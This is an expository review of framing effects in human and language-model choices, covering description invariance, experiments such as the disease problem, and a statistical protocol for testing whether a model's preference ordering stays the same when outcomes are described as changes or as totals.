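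The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the same act differently under two descriptions, even when one knows that both describe the same act. His example is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who can kill his daughter as a sacrifice to the goddess Artemis. Killing her would be both obeying a goddess and murdering a child, and each description brings out a different reason. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, doubts that this argument helps with simpler cases. It is hard to think of a reason that applies to a project with a 70% chance of success but not to one with a 30% chance of failure.

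Changes and totals seem to fall between these cases. "The town loses three beds" draws attention to the patients who have to leave, while "the town ends with 17 beds" draws attention to the patients it can still treat. Either description could sway an agent that hasn't decided how to weigh the two groups, but an agent that has decided should give the same answer to both.

People respond to the words that describe their actions. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which the money at stake stays the same and the language changes. In one, people were more likely to turn down a share of money when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another, people chose between an equal division and a larger total shared unequally. They were more likely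 to choose the larger total when it was labelled "more generous", and less likely to choose it when the equal division was labelled "more fair".

Some of these experiments also change the baseline. In the usual dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. In a variant, the other player starts with the money and the decision maker can take some of it, so the same final split can result from giving or taking. Some studies found that people left the other player with more in the taking version, but several others did not replicate this.

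Capraro and colleagues conclude that a realistic utility function has to depend on how an action is described as well as on the payoffs. Such a function may be the best way to predict what people do, but it offers little help in finding out which of two outcomes a person prefers, because the answer would depend on how the question is worded.

### Preferences that leave room for either answer

The standard case for invariance also assumes that the agent has a settled ranking. McKenzie and colleagues think this is often false. A person might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. If she buys it for $15 one day and declines it at that price another day, neither choice goes against her values.

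The council whose exchange rate shifted with the wording may have decided only that an ambulance is worth somewhere between four and seven beds. Choosing three beds over the ambulance would then be a mistake, but with five or six beds on offer, either choice would be acceptable, and the wording could affect which one the council makes.

Lacking a preference is different from being exactly indifferent. If the council were indifferent between five beds and the ambulance, adding a sixth bed would make it choose the beds. If it hasn't decided how to compare the two, a sixth bed may make no difference. McKenzie and colleagues argue that exact indifference should be rare, so unsettled preferences could account for many more framing effects than indifference could.

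Choices that are each acceptable can add up to a bad one. A person may have no settled preference between $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, or between a sure loss of $750 and the gamble offered instead. But nobody who wants more money should choose the combination that is $10 worse. Likewise, a council with no preference between the beds and the ambulance has no reason to pay the supplier to switch, let alone to pay twice. An agent with unsettled preferences therefore has to keep track of what it has already chosen. McKenzie and colleagues' account of rational choice similarly requires some choices to depend on earlier ones.

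### The disease problem with complete descriptions

Researchers have tested several of these defences on the disease problem, in which 72% of people chose the sure programme when told that 200 of 600 people would be saved, and 22% chose it when told that 400 would die. The sure and risky programmes save the same number of people on average, so someone who cares only about that number should be indifferent between them. Indifference alone doesn't explain why the wording shifts so many choices in the same direction.

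David Mandel proposed in 2014 that people read the numbers as minimums. "At least 200 people will be saved" allows for more survivors, while "at least 400 people will die" allows for more deaths. On that reading, the sure programme really is more attractive in the first wording. Mandel replicated the usual effect, with 58% choosing the sure programme when it was described in lives saved and 26% when it was described in deaths. When he put "exactly" before the numbers, the figures were 59% and 43%.

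The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used "exactly" in his classes, and over two years 63% of his students chose the sure programme under the first wording and 25% under the second. In a further experiment, Mandel found the effect among people who took the number to mean "at least" but not among those who took it to be exact. But people sorted themselves into these groups by how they read the text, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. McKenzie and colleagues add that the explanation is implausible for gambles over money, such as the 1979 pair, because few people would take "a sure gain of 500" to mean 500 or more.

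Another problem is that the original wording describes only part of the sure option, while it gives both the good and the bad outcome of the gamble. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400 people, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 survivors. In complete versions, the sure option reads "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" or "200 people will not die and 400 people will die". Several early studies found that the framing effect disappeared with these complete descriptions, but the studies typically had fewer than 100 participants.

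DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, varied how completely both options were described. Each description could state the option's good aspect, its bad aspect or both, which gives nine combinations for gains and nine for losses. Each participant saw one of the 18 combinations and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With complete descriptions, the framing effect was about half its usual size, but only 97 of the 1,427 participants read complete descriptions.

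DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults and assigned 477 of them to the complete versions. The sample resembled the US population in most respects but had too few people over 60 and too few without a college education. DeKay also varied which option came first, because the earlier study had always listed the sure option first.

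| Description of the options | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (half of the sure option missing) | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Good side of one option against bad side of the other, arranged to enlarge the effect | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| The same, arranged to reverse the effect | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

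The bottom two rows show how much depends on what the text leaves out. In the enlarged version, people who read about gains saw "200 people are saved" next to "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved", and 11.3% of their choices were for the gamble. People who read about losses saw "400 people die" next to "a 1/3 chance that no people die", and 82.3% of theirs were. (The actual numbers varied between scenarios.)

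With complete descriptions, a little over 40% of the standard gap remained. The odds of choosing the gamble were 1.84 times as high under the loss wording as under the gain wording, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.5. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios and with either option listed first. It also appeared in seven of the nine comparisons in which the gain and loss versions mentioned the same aspects. This is strong evidence that missing information causes part of the framing effect but not all of it. The "at least" reading can't easily explain the rest, because a text that accounts for all 600 people rules out extra survivors.

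Choices still shifted between the two complete wordings, but most were for the sure option under both. If the two groups were alike, at least about 10 choices in 100 would have changed with the wording.

DeKay suggests that the remaining effect comes from the words themselves. In his best-fitting model, a description that gives only the good aspect scores +1 and one that gives only the bad aspect scores −1, except that negated phrases in the sure option count for less. "400 people will not be saved" scores only −0.23, so it is much milder than "no people will be saved". A complete sure option gets the average of its two parts:

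gain wording: (1 − 0.23) / 2 ≈ +0.39

loss wording: (0.23 − 1) / 2 ≈ −0.39

The complete gamble scores 0 in both cases, so the sure option looks slightly better than the gamble in one version and slightly worse in the other. DeKay added this adjustment after seeing the results and estimated its size from them, which is a reason for caution. But the same value also removed the remaining effect in both 2024 samples.

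### A test of equivalence

Kahneman and Tversky left it to the decision maker to judge whether "400 people will not be saved" and "400 people will die" mean the same thing. They reported that people who had given conflicting answers were puzzled and wanted to be consistent.

Later evidence is less clear. Deborah Frisch asked people who had changed their answer between two versions of the disease problem whether both versions deserved the same answer, and 69% said yes in one experiment but only 47% in another. In a study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, just over half of participants thought a patient would do well to be influenced by whether her doctor said "80% of patients cured" or "20% of patients remain sick". Reading an argument for invariance made no significant difference. In their version of the disease problem, people who had switched found switching more reasonable than others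 did. They may have had better reasons, or they may have been defending their own choice.

It seems better to ask people what they think the facts are. Two descriptions are equivalent for an agent if it infers the same baseline, total and alternative from both. For the hospital, an investigator would ask how many beds the town had before, how many it will have afterwards, and what will happen if the council turns the offer down. If someone answers 20, 25 and "it stays at 20" for both "five more beds" and "25 beds", but chooses differently between the two descriptions, that is a framing effect.

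In the disease problem, someone who reads the numbers as minimums would expect at least 200 survivors from one wording and at most 200 from the other. Because these totals differ, switching choices between the wordings would not be inconsistent. Researchers also dispute what "lives saved" implies to a language model, so it is useful that a model can answer the same questions.

The test counts totals that people can work out when asked, even if they didn't work them out while choosing. Respondents to the 1979 problems could surely have added the gift to the outcomes, but most seem not to have done so. Description invariance rules out this kind of failure. If the test counted only totals that people had already worked out for themselves, almost no reversal would count as a violation. Questions about the totals should come after the choice, or go to a separate group of people, since asking someone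 for the total may prompt her to use it.

The test does not detect a leaked opinion, because two readers can agree on all three facts and still disagree about what the speaker recommends. An investigator can reduce this problem by telling readers that a coin toss decided the wording. The test also does not show whether the agent had a settled preference. The investigator needs to observe more choices to determine that, including some in which one option is clearly better.

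## How to measure whether an ordering survives redescription

To test whether a language model ranks a town's options in the same order when outcomes are described as changes and as totals, an investigator needs many pairs of outcomes and several answers for each pair, because the model's answers vary even when the question stays the same.

### The protocol

1. Write every outcome in two versions that both state the baseline: "The town has 20 hospital beds and gains 5" and "The town has 20 hospital beds and ends with 25". Add a reworded control, such as "The town has 20 hospital beds and gets 5 extra".
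2. In separate conversations, check that the model infers the same baseline, total and alternative from both versions. Rewrite or drop any outcome that fails.
3. Ask the model to choose between every pair of outcomes, with both outcomes in the same kind of description. Present each pair in both orders, repeat each question several times, and start a new conversation each time.
4. Fit one utility function to the choices under each description, leaving some choices out.
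5. Compare the two functions, and check whether they differ by more than two functions fitted to separate batches of answers to the same description.

The reworded control measures how many answers change when only the wording does. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of six model families, used paraphrases as this control. Retelling a story in value-laden terms changed answers 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. More vivid retellings changed answers no more often than paraphrasing, so without the control, their flip rate could have been mistaken for an effect of vividness.

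Alternating between the descriptions is also safer than finishing one before starting the other, because a model's answers can drift. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the prompt and the model version were the same. An investigator who had tested totals on the first date and changes on the second would have mistaken this drift for a framing effect.

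The number of questions grows quickly, since n outcomes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports 102,960 queries for 144 scenarios, ten for each of 10,296 pairs. Comparing two descriptions would need twice as many. Mazeika and colleagues save queries by refitting the utilities after each round and asking about pairs that look close or that contain rarely compared outcomes. In a framing test, the investigator should ask about the same pairs under both descriptions. Otherwise the two utility functions might differ only because they were fitted to different pairs.

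### What each measure shows and hides

Suppose the town has 20 beds and two ambulances, and the investigator tests five outcomes. The scores below are fitted utilities, scaled so that one extra bed is worth one point.

| Change description | Total description | Score as a change | Score as a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 beds | Ends with 40 beds | 20 | 20 |
| Gains 15 beds | Ends with 35 beds | 15 | 15 |
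| Gains 11 beds | Ends with 31 beds | 11 | 11 |
| Gains 1 ambulance | Ends with 3 ambulances | 10 | 2 |
| Gains 1 bed | Ends with 21 beds | 1 | 1 |

The two rankings are identical, but an ambulance is worth ten beds when outcomes are described as changes and two when they are described as totals. The choice between the ambulance and five beds would therefore reverse. The test does not detect this reversal because none of its outcomes adds between two and ten beds.

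The flip rate is the share of matched questions on which the choice differs between the two descriptions. Here it is zero if the investigator compares the model's majority choice on each of the ten pairs, but higher if she compares single answers. Suppose each point adds 0.2 to the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model then chooses 11 beds over the ambulance 86% of the time under total descriptions and 55% of the time under change descriptions, so single answers will often differ even though the order is the same.

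A flip rate also ignores the direction of the flips. Ten flips towards the ambulance suggest a framing effect, while five each way could easily be noise. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make a similar point about models that change their answers when a user objects, since a single rate combines corrections with capitulations. They also found that the effects grew several-fold when a model was close to undecided. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the investigator includes.

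Rank correlation compares the two orderings directly. Kendall's version counts the pairs that both descriptions rank the same way (C) and the pairs that they rank in opposite ways (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Among five outcomes, swapping two neighbours reverses one of the ten pairs and gives τ = 0.8. τ falls by the same amount whether the neighbours were nearly tied or far apart.

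The Pearson correlation of fitted utilities reflects the distances between them, but extreme outcomes can dominate it. Suppose five outcomes have utilities of 0, 10, 11, 12 and 100 under one description and 0, 12, 11, 10 and 100 under the other. The correlation is 0.999, although the three middle outcomes are in reverse order and τ is only 0.4. In the table above, the correlation is lower, at 0.90, although no pair has changed places. A high correlation between fitted utilities, such as Mazeika and colleagues found when they reworded their questions, therefore doesn't rule out reversals among outcomes of similar value. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If change descriptions halved every difference in utility, the model's choices would be much less decisive, but the correlation would still be 1.

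The ratio of exchange rates, 10/2 = 5 in the table, reflects a framing effect that the rankings don't show. But the ratio depends on how the investigator estimates values between the tested amounts. No amount between one bed and 11 was tested, so both exchange rates are calculated as if each bed in between adds the same value. Testing three, five and seven beds would make the estimates more reliable and show the reversals directly.

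The last measure compares how well a shared ordering and separate orderings predict held-out choices. The investigator fits the shared ordering to the choices under both descriptions, and a separate ordering to the choices under each. Suppose the model picks the beds over the ambulance 80% of the time under total descriptions and 30% under change descriptions. A shared ordering puts the beds first and is right in 55% of cases, the average of 80% and 30%. Separate orderings put the ambulance first under change descriptions, so they are right in 75% of cases, the average of 80% and 70%. Testing on held-out choices matters because separate orderings have more freedom to fit noise.

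High accuracy under each description doesn't show that the ordering is the same under both. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted rankings passed a check of 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. Passing such a check under both descriptions would show only that the model has an ordering under each. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another. In the five-outcome example, the shared ordering predicts choices exactly as accurately as the separate ones. Scoring the predicted probabilities, and not just which option the ordering favours, would reveal the difference.

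### Separating framing from randomness

Suppose the model chooses the beds with probability p under one description and q under the other, and its answers are independent. Two answers disagree if the first is "beds" and the second is "ambulance", or the other way round. The probability of this is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The model also disagrees with itself when the description stays the same. Two answers under the first description differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and subtracting it from the disagreement between descriptions leaves

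p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

| Quantity | Formula | With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between descriptions | p + q − 2pq | 0.50 |
| Average disagreement within a description | p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) | 0.41 |
| Excess disagreement | (p − q)² | 0.09 |
| Disagreement that no pairing can remove | \|p − q\| | 0.30 |

A flip rate of 50% is only 9 percentage points above the 41% that repeating the same question would produce. The description can still affect more than 9% of answers. Take 100 answers under each description, with 80 for the beds under one and 50 under the other. Even if the investigator pairs them to match as often as possible, 50 pairs agree on the beds, 20 agree on the ambulance, and 30 disagree.

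Both corrected measures are useful, but they behave differently in small samples. If p and q are both 0.5 and the investigator collects ten answers under each description, the observed shares will differ by about 0.18 on average by chance, so the estimate of |p − q| is too high when samples are small. The excess disagreement doesn't have this problem if the investigator estimates disagreement within a description by comparing different answers. It is sometimes negative, but it averages zero when the description has no effect.

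A real difference between p and q can occur without a reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce different choice shares when one way of measuring them is noisier than another. If the noise is symmetric, stability only requires both shares to be on the same side of 50%. A model that chooses the beds 90% of the time under total descriptions and 60% under change descriptions may simply find changes harder to compare. Shares of 80% and 50% don't establish a reversal either, because 50% is on the boundary.

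This test works for one model and one pair of outcomes at a time, and averaging over several models can mislead. Suppose one model chooses the beds 100% of the time under totals and 60% under changes, and another chooses them 10% of the time under both. Neither model reverses its preference, but the average falls from 55% under totals to 35% under changes, which looks like a reversal because it crosses 50%.

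The results of published noise checks vary widely, so an investigator can't safely rely on those from another study. When *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) repeated its baseline questions about medical triage, the shares moved by 1.1 points on average, compared with 15 points for the influences under study. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which covered medical, legal and other advice, also found far more disagreement between gain and loss wordings than between repeats. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), however, changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice test altered answers about as often as asking again for two of three closed models. Noise also differs between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the number of results that changed between two runs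 ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero makes most repeated answers identical, even when the preference behind them is weak. A nearly indifferent model will keep giving the same answer until some trivial change in the prompt reverses its choice. At zero temperature, the investigator therefore needs to test several rewordings of each description, because repeating the same prompt reveals little about how strong a preference is.

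### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

A preregistered experiment from 2026, still a work in progress, illustrates the lower bound |p − q|. The experimenter offered four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a larger one. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each.

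A model with a stable ordering should put a higher price on the gamble it chooses. In experiments that began with Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, people often chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher.

Let p be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble, and q the probability that it gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time. It prices the riskier gamble higher 60% of the time, the safer one higher 30% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time. Then p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, so choice and price disagree at a rate of 0.59. The rate would be at least 0.45 however the experimenter paired the answers.

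The experiment covered 28 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. The table gives averages over the four models for the main prompt format, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings the developers offered.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
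| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced total disagreement by 17.7 points but the lower bound by only 7.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from answers becoming less random, and much less of it from a narrower gap between choosing and pricing. With ten answers per question, chance inflates the lower bound somewhat, but it can't easily explain why disagreement in one direction was more than four times as common as in the other.

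The models were rarely inconsistent on eight other pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so they could evidently compare gambles in simple cases. Choosing may draw attention to the probabilities and pricing to the prizes, or the models may have learned the human pattern from their training data. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The averages also don't show how many pairs had p and q on opposite sides of one half, which a reversal requires if the noise is symmetric.

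The human evidence has become less clear on this point. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, they could reject stable preferences in only about 20%. With data that linked each person's choices to their valuations, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments, but only about half of these groups showed more caution in choices than in valuations.

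The gambles had the same descriptions throughout, so none of this compares changes with totals. But it does mean a framing test has to ask the model the same question under both descriptions. Asking which change it prefers but which total is worth more would mix the effect of the description with the effect of the question.

### Confounds

A model that always picks the first option never changes its answer when the description changes. Its flip rate is zero even though it has no preference between the outcomes. Asking each pair in both orders exposes this position bias, and a small addition to the Bradley–Terry model can measure it:

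P(A over B when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b)))

Here b is the advantage an option gains from being presented first. Estimating b separately for each description is best, because a stronger position bias under one of them could otherwise be mistaken for a framing effect.

Cancelling the average effect of position doesn't make a ranking stable. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small language models the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They read each ranking from the model's internal probabilities, so only the order of the list could change it. The average τ between rankings was 0.58 to 0.70. One correction method made an item's chance of reaching the top five depend less on its position in the list, but τ fell below 0.13. Large models choosing between two options may do much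 better, but the investigator should still report how often the order of the options changes the answer.

Labels can have a similar effect. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 53% of those from the much smaller Llama 2 7B. These models are old, and some answers would have changed even if the same question had been repeated unchanged. Oh and Demberg also found that an earlier study had labelled the option that spared more people "Case 1" about three quarters of the time, so a bias towards "Case 1" looked like a preference for saving more lives. A test of changes and totals should put the larger outcome first half the time and give it each label equally often.

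Answer format also matters, because a model that can reason first may convert every change into a total by adding it to the baseline, which a model that must reply with one word has no room to do. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, let the model reason freely and then used a second prompt to extract its choice. Running the test both with free reasoning and with one-word answers would show whether a framing effect depends on the model skipping this addition.

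Refusals can look like preferences. In a second round of trolley tests, Himmelreich asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" and it said "yes" only 14% of the time, but 69% of its answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, 99% of its answers were "yes". Dropping the unclear answers isn't safe if one description produces more of them. "Uncertain" also needs its own category, because nearly all the changes that Zhang and colleagues recorded were into or out of "uncertain" rather than between "yes" and "no".

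A worst-case calculation can show whether unusable responses could explain a result. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models responded 1,640 times to each of two logically equivalent prompts. They chose option B 70 times under the first and 1,128 times under the second, and 98 and 166 responses, respectively, were unusable. Even if all 98 had been B and none of the 166 had, B's share would have been 10% under the first prompt and 69% under the second. Unusable responses can't explain this gap, though they could explain one of five percentage points.

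Forcing the model to choose avoids missing answers but can record a preference where there is none. If the model splits its choices evenly between five beds and an ambulance, offering a sixth bed can help distinguish indifference from an unsettled preference.

Arithmetic mistakes matter mainly when baselines differ or when the value of one more bed depends on how many the town already has. If a model adds 47 beds to 188 and gets 225, it will undervalue that outcome only under the change description. It is unclear how often models make this mistake while choosing, and a model that gives the right total in step 2 could still miscalculate it when making a one-word choice. An investigator can include both easy and hard sums and check whether flips are more common with the hard ones.

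Finally, a model may repeat what it has read about a famous problem. Recall could make it copy the human reversal or give the consistent answer that textbooks recommend. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o's 14% rose to 100% when he described the trolley problem in full instead of naming it. In the harder footbridge version, where saving people means pushing someone to their death, the figure for o3-mini rose from 2% to 71%. A description also supplies details that a name leaves out, so recall may be only part of the reason. Using new numbers and unfamiliar goods reduces the risk of recall. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), for instance, tests models with two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tanas.

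## Language models choosing between gains, losses and final amounts

Researchers have tested language models on many of the classic framing problems, including the 1979 pair. In that pair, a gift of 1,000 and a sure gain of 500 lead to the same total as a gift of 2,000 and a sure loss of 500. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the pair to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, aiming for 100 runs with each model. Every prompt contained both problems and an instruction to treat them as separate.

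GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and then gambled on the loss in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in all 100 runs. The three models that switched gave the human majority's answers more uniformly than people did. They did so even though each prompt contained everything needed to compare the totals, whereas each of the original respondents saw only one problem.

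Llama 3 70B's consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt always listed the gamble as option A and the sure amount as option B, so a model that tended to answer "B" regardless of the content would have given the same answers. Llama was also less consistent on a modified version of the calculator problem, in which people will make a trip to save money on a cheap item but not on an expensive one. It gave the typical human answer every time.

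Like the original experiment, this one compares gains with losses. Bini and colleagues also tried a remedy that comes closer to comparing changes with totals. They told the models to list each possible outcome as total wealth, score the totals with a function in which each extra dollar adds less than the last, and choose the option with the highest average score. A model that did this correctly would take the sure 1,500 in both problems. But the share of rational answers was about 10 percentage points lower than with a one-sentence prompt to act as a rational investor, a difference that was not statistically significant.

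Totals could still make a difference to the models despite this result. It pools three questions and all twelve models, so worse answers to the other two questions could hide better answers to the 1979 pair. The models also had to work out the totals themselves. The answer template for the pair puts the choice before a short explanation, so if Bini and colleagues kept that template, the models had to choose before writing down any calculations.

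A cleaner test would state the totals in the options, but such tests seem to be rare. Most experiments on language models compare gains with losses.

### Sure options worded as gains or losses

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios, one each about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each puts 600 units at risk, or $600,000 for the fund. The safe option keeps a third of them, and the risky option keeps either all or none. Each scenario has a gain version, such as "200 people are saved for certain", and a loss version, such as "400 people will die for certain". The models answered with a single letter, and the order of the options varied at random.

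| Model | Chose the safe option, gain wording | Chose the safe option, loss wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

(The differences come from unrounded shares, with 120 answers per wording.)

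Four of the six models preferred the safe option under one wording and the gamble under the other. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the safe option under both wordings, but by a smaller margin under the loss wording. These results are averages over four topics, so they don't show on how many topics each model's preference reversed.

Most of the gaps are large compared with those found in people. In DeKay's survey of American adults, the standard descriptions produced a difference of 23.7 points, though the scenarios were different. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their scenarios to 198 students, who could read extra information first. When students had read little or none of it, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. But the students always saw the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire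 as losses, so differences between the topics could explain some of that gap.

The size of a model's gap also depended on the exact phrasing of the scenarios. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased them without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, the gap varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A gap measured with one version is therefore a poor guide to the same model's gap with another.

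Like the original disease problem, these scenarios describe the gamble completely but the safe option only in part. This mismatch accounts for more than half of the framing effect in people, and it may also contribute to these gaps.

### Models that reason first

Chandramouli and Gernand asked for direct answers and switched off Gemini's reasoning step. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested both models that reason before answering and models that don't. They gave variations on three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States, then compared all the answers with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the higher expected payoff.

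The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. The choices of reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with those of the payoff maximiser at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Neither group closely resembled people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42.

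Ge and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are insensitive to gain/loss framing. Their measure of this needs some care. If p is the share of answers that favour a given gamble, the score for a pair is

consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

An agent gets the top score if it prefers the gamble among gains exactly as often as it rejects that gamble among losses. This scoring makes sense only if the loss version turns each prize into a loss of the same size, so that the gamble that had the higher average payoff now has the lower one. In that case, the two versions describe different outcomes.

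The measure can therefore give a high score to the human pattern. Someone who takes the safer gamble 80% of the time among gains and the riskier one 80% of the time among losses scores 1 − |0.8 − 0.8| = 1. A consistently cautious person, who takes the safer gamble 80% of the time in both cases and so the riskier one only 20% of the time among losses, scores 1 − |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.4. This may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that gain/loss framing affected people less than it affected conversational models.

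The correlations with the payoff maximiser are better evidence that reasoning models would keep their ordering under redescription. Adding a baseline b to every outcome x raises the average of each gamble by the same amount:

average of (b + x) = b + average of x

An agent that compares average payoffs will make the same choice whether outcomes are described as changes or totals, as long as one average is higher. If the averages are equal, its choice must depend on something else.

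In each scenario in Payne's *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), the model chooses between 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. The gain version describes the points as an advantage to win, and the loss version describes them as a setback to prevent. Payne ran each version 25 times with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode.

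| Scenario | Chose the safest option, gain version | Chose the safest option, loss version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 88.8% | 8.0% | 80.8 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42.3 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30.4 |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3.2 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −5.9 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −45.6 |

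Payne concludes that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. His figures don't support this as a general rule, because the largest effect came from the championship and the largest reverse effect from the career change, both civilian scenarios. The border and maritime scenarios did produce larger effects than the business merger.

The championship result is also hard to count as a framing effect. In the gain version the game is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. Half a point could decide the first game but not the second, so a sensible coach might play safe in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for gambling. The two versions have different baselines and different totals, so they aren't equivalent.

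In Payne's experiment, the models with reasoning behaved much like the others. Claude Sonnet 4's choices shifted about as much with reasoning as without it. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time. In one answer it calculated that all three options had an expected value of 0.5 and chose to negotiate because that avoided risk. In another it made the same calculation but chose a military response because that would deter the opponent.

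Ge and colleagues may have found a split where Payne did not because their gambles always have one option with a higher expected payoff, which a model can find by calculating. In Payne's gambles the expected payoffs are equal, so the model has to rely on how the options are described. The 1979 pair also offers options with equal expected payoffs, since a sure 500 equals the average of 1,000 and nothing. A reasoning model's success with gambles where one option pays more on average is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle that pair.

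### Advice about a single course of action

People often ask a model whether to go ahead with a single plan. Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 such situations about health, money, careers and legal claims. They gave either the chance of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the matching chance that it would not happen. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The gain and loss wordings led to different recommendations in 32.41% of cases, but only 0.63% switched between "yes" and "no". Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and another 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain". The wording therefore often determined whether a model gave a definite answer.

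Randomness explains only part of why answers change between wordings. In a smaller experiment with more conversational prompts, two answers differed 7.12% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.32% of the time when it was different.

The loss wording made models more cautious in the advice task, whereas in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios it made them gamble. The wording applies to different options in the two tasks. In a choice between a sure loss and a gamble, it makes the sure option unattractive, and the gamble offers a chance to avoid the loss. In the advice task, it describes the plan itself, as in "a 40% chance of not succeeding", and the alternative is to do nothing. A model may therefore seem reckless in one task and timid in the other, and neither result establishes its general attitude to risk.

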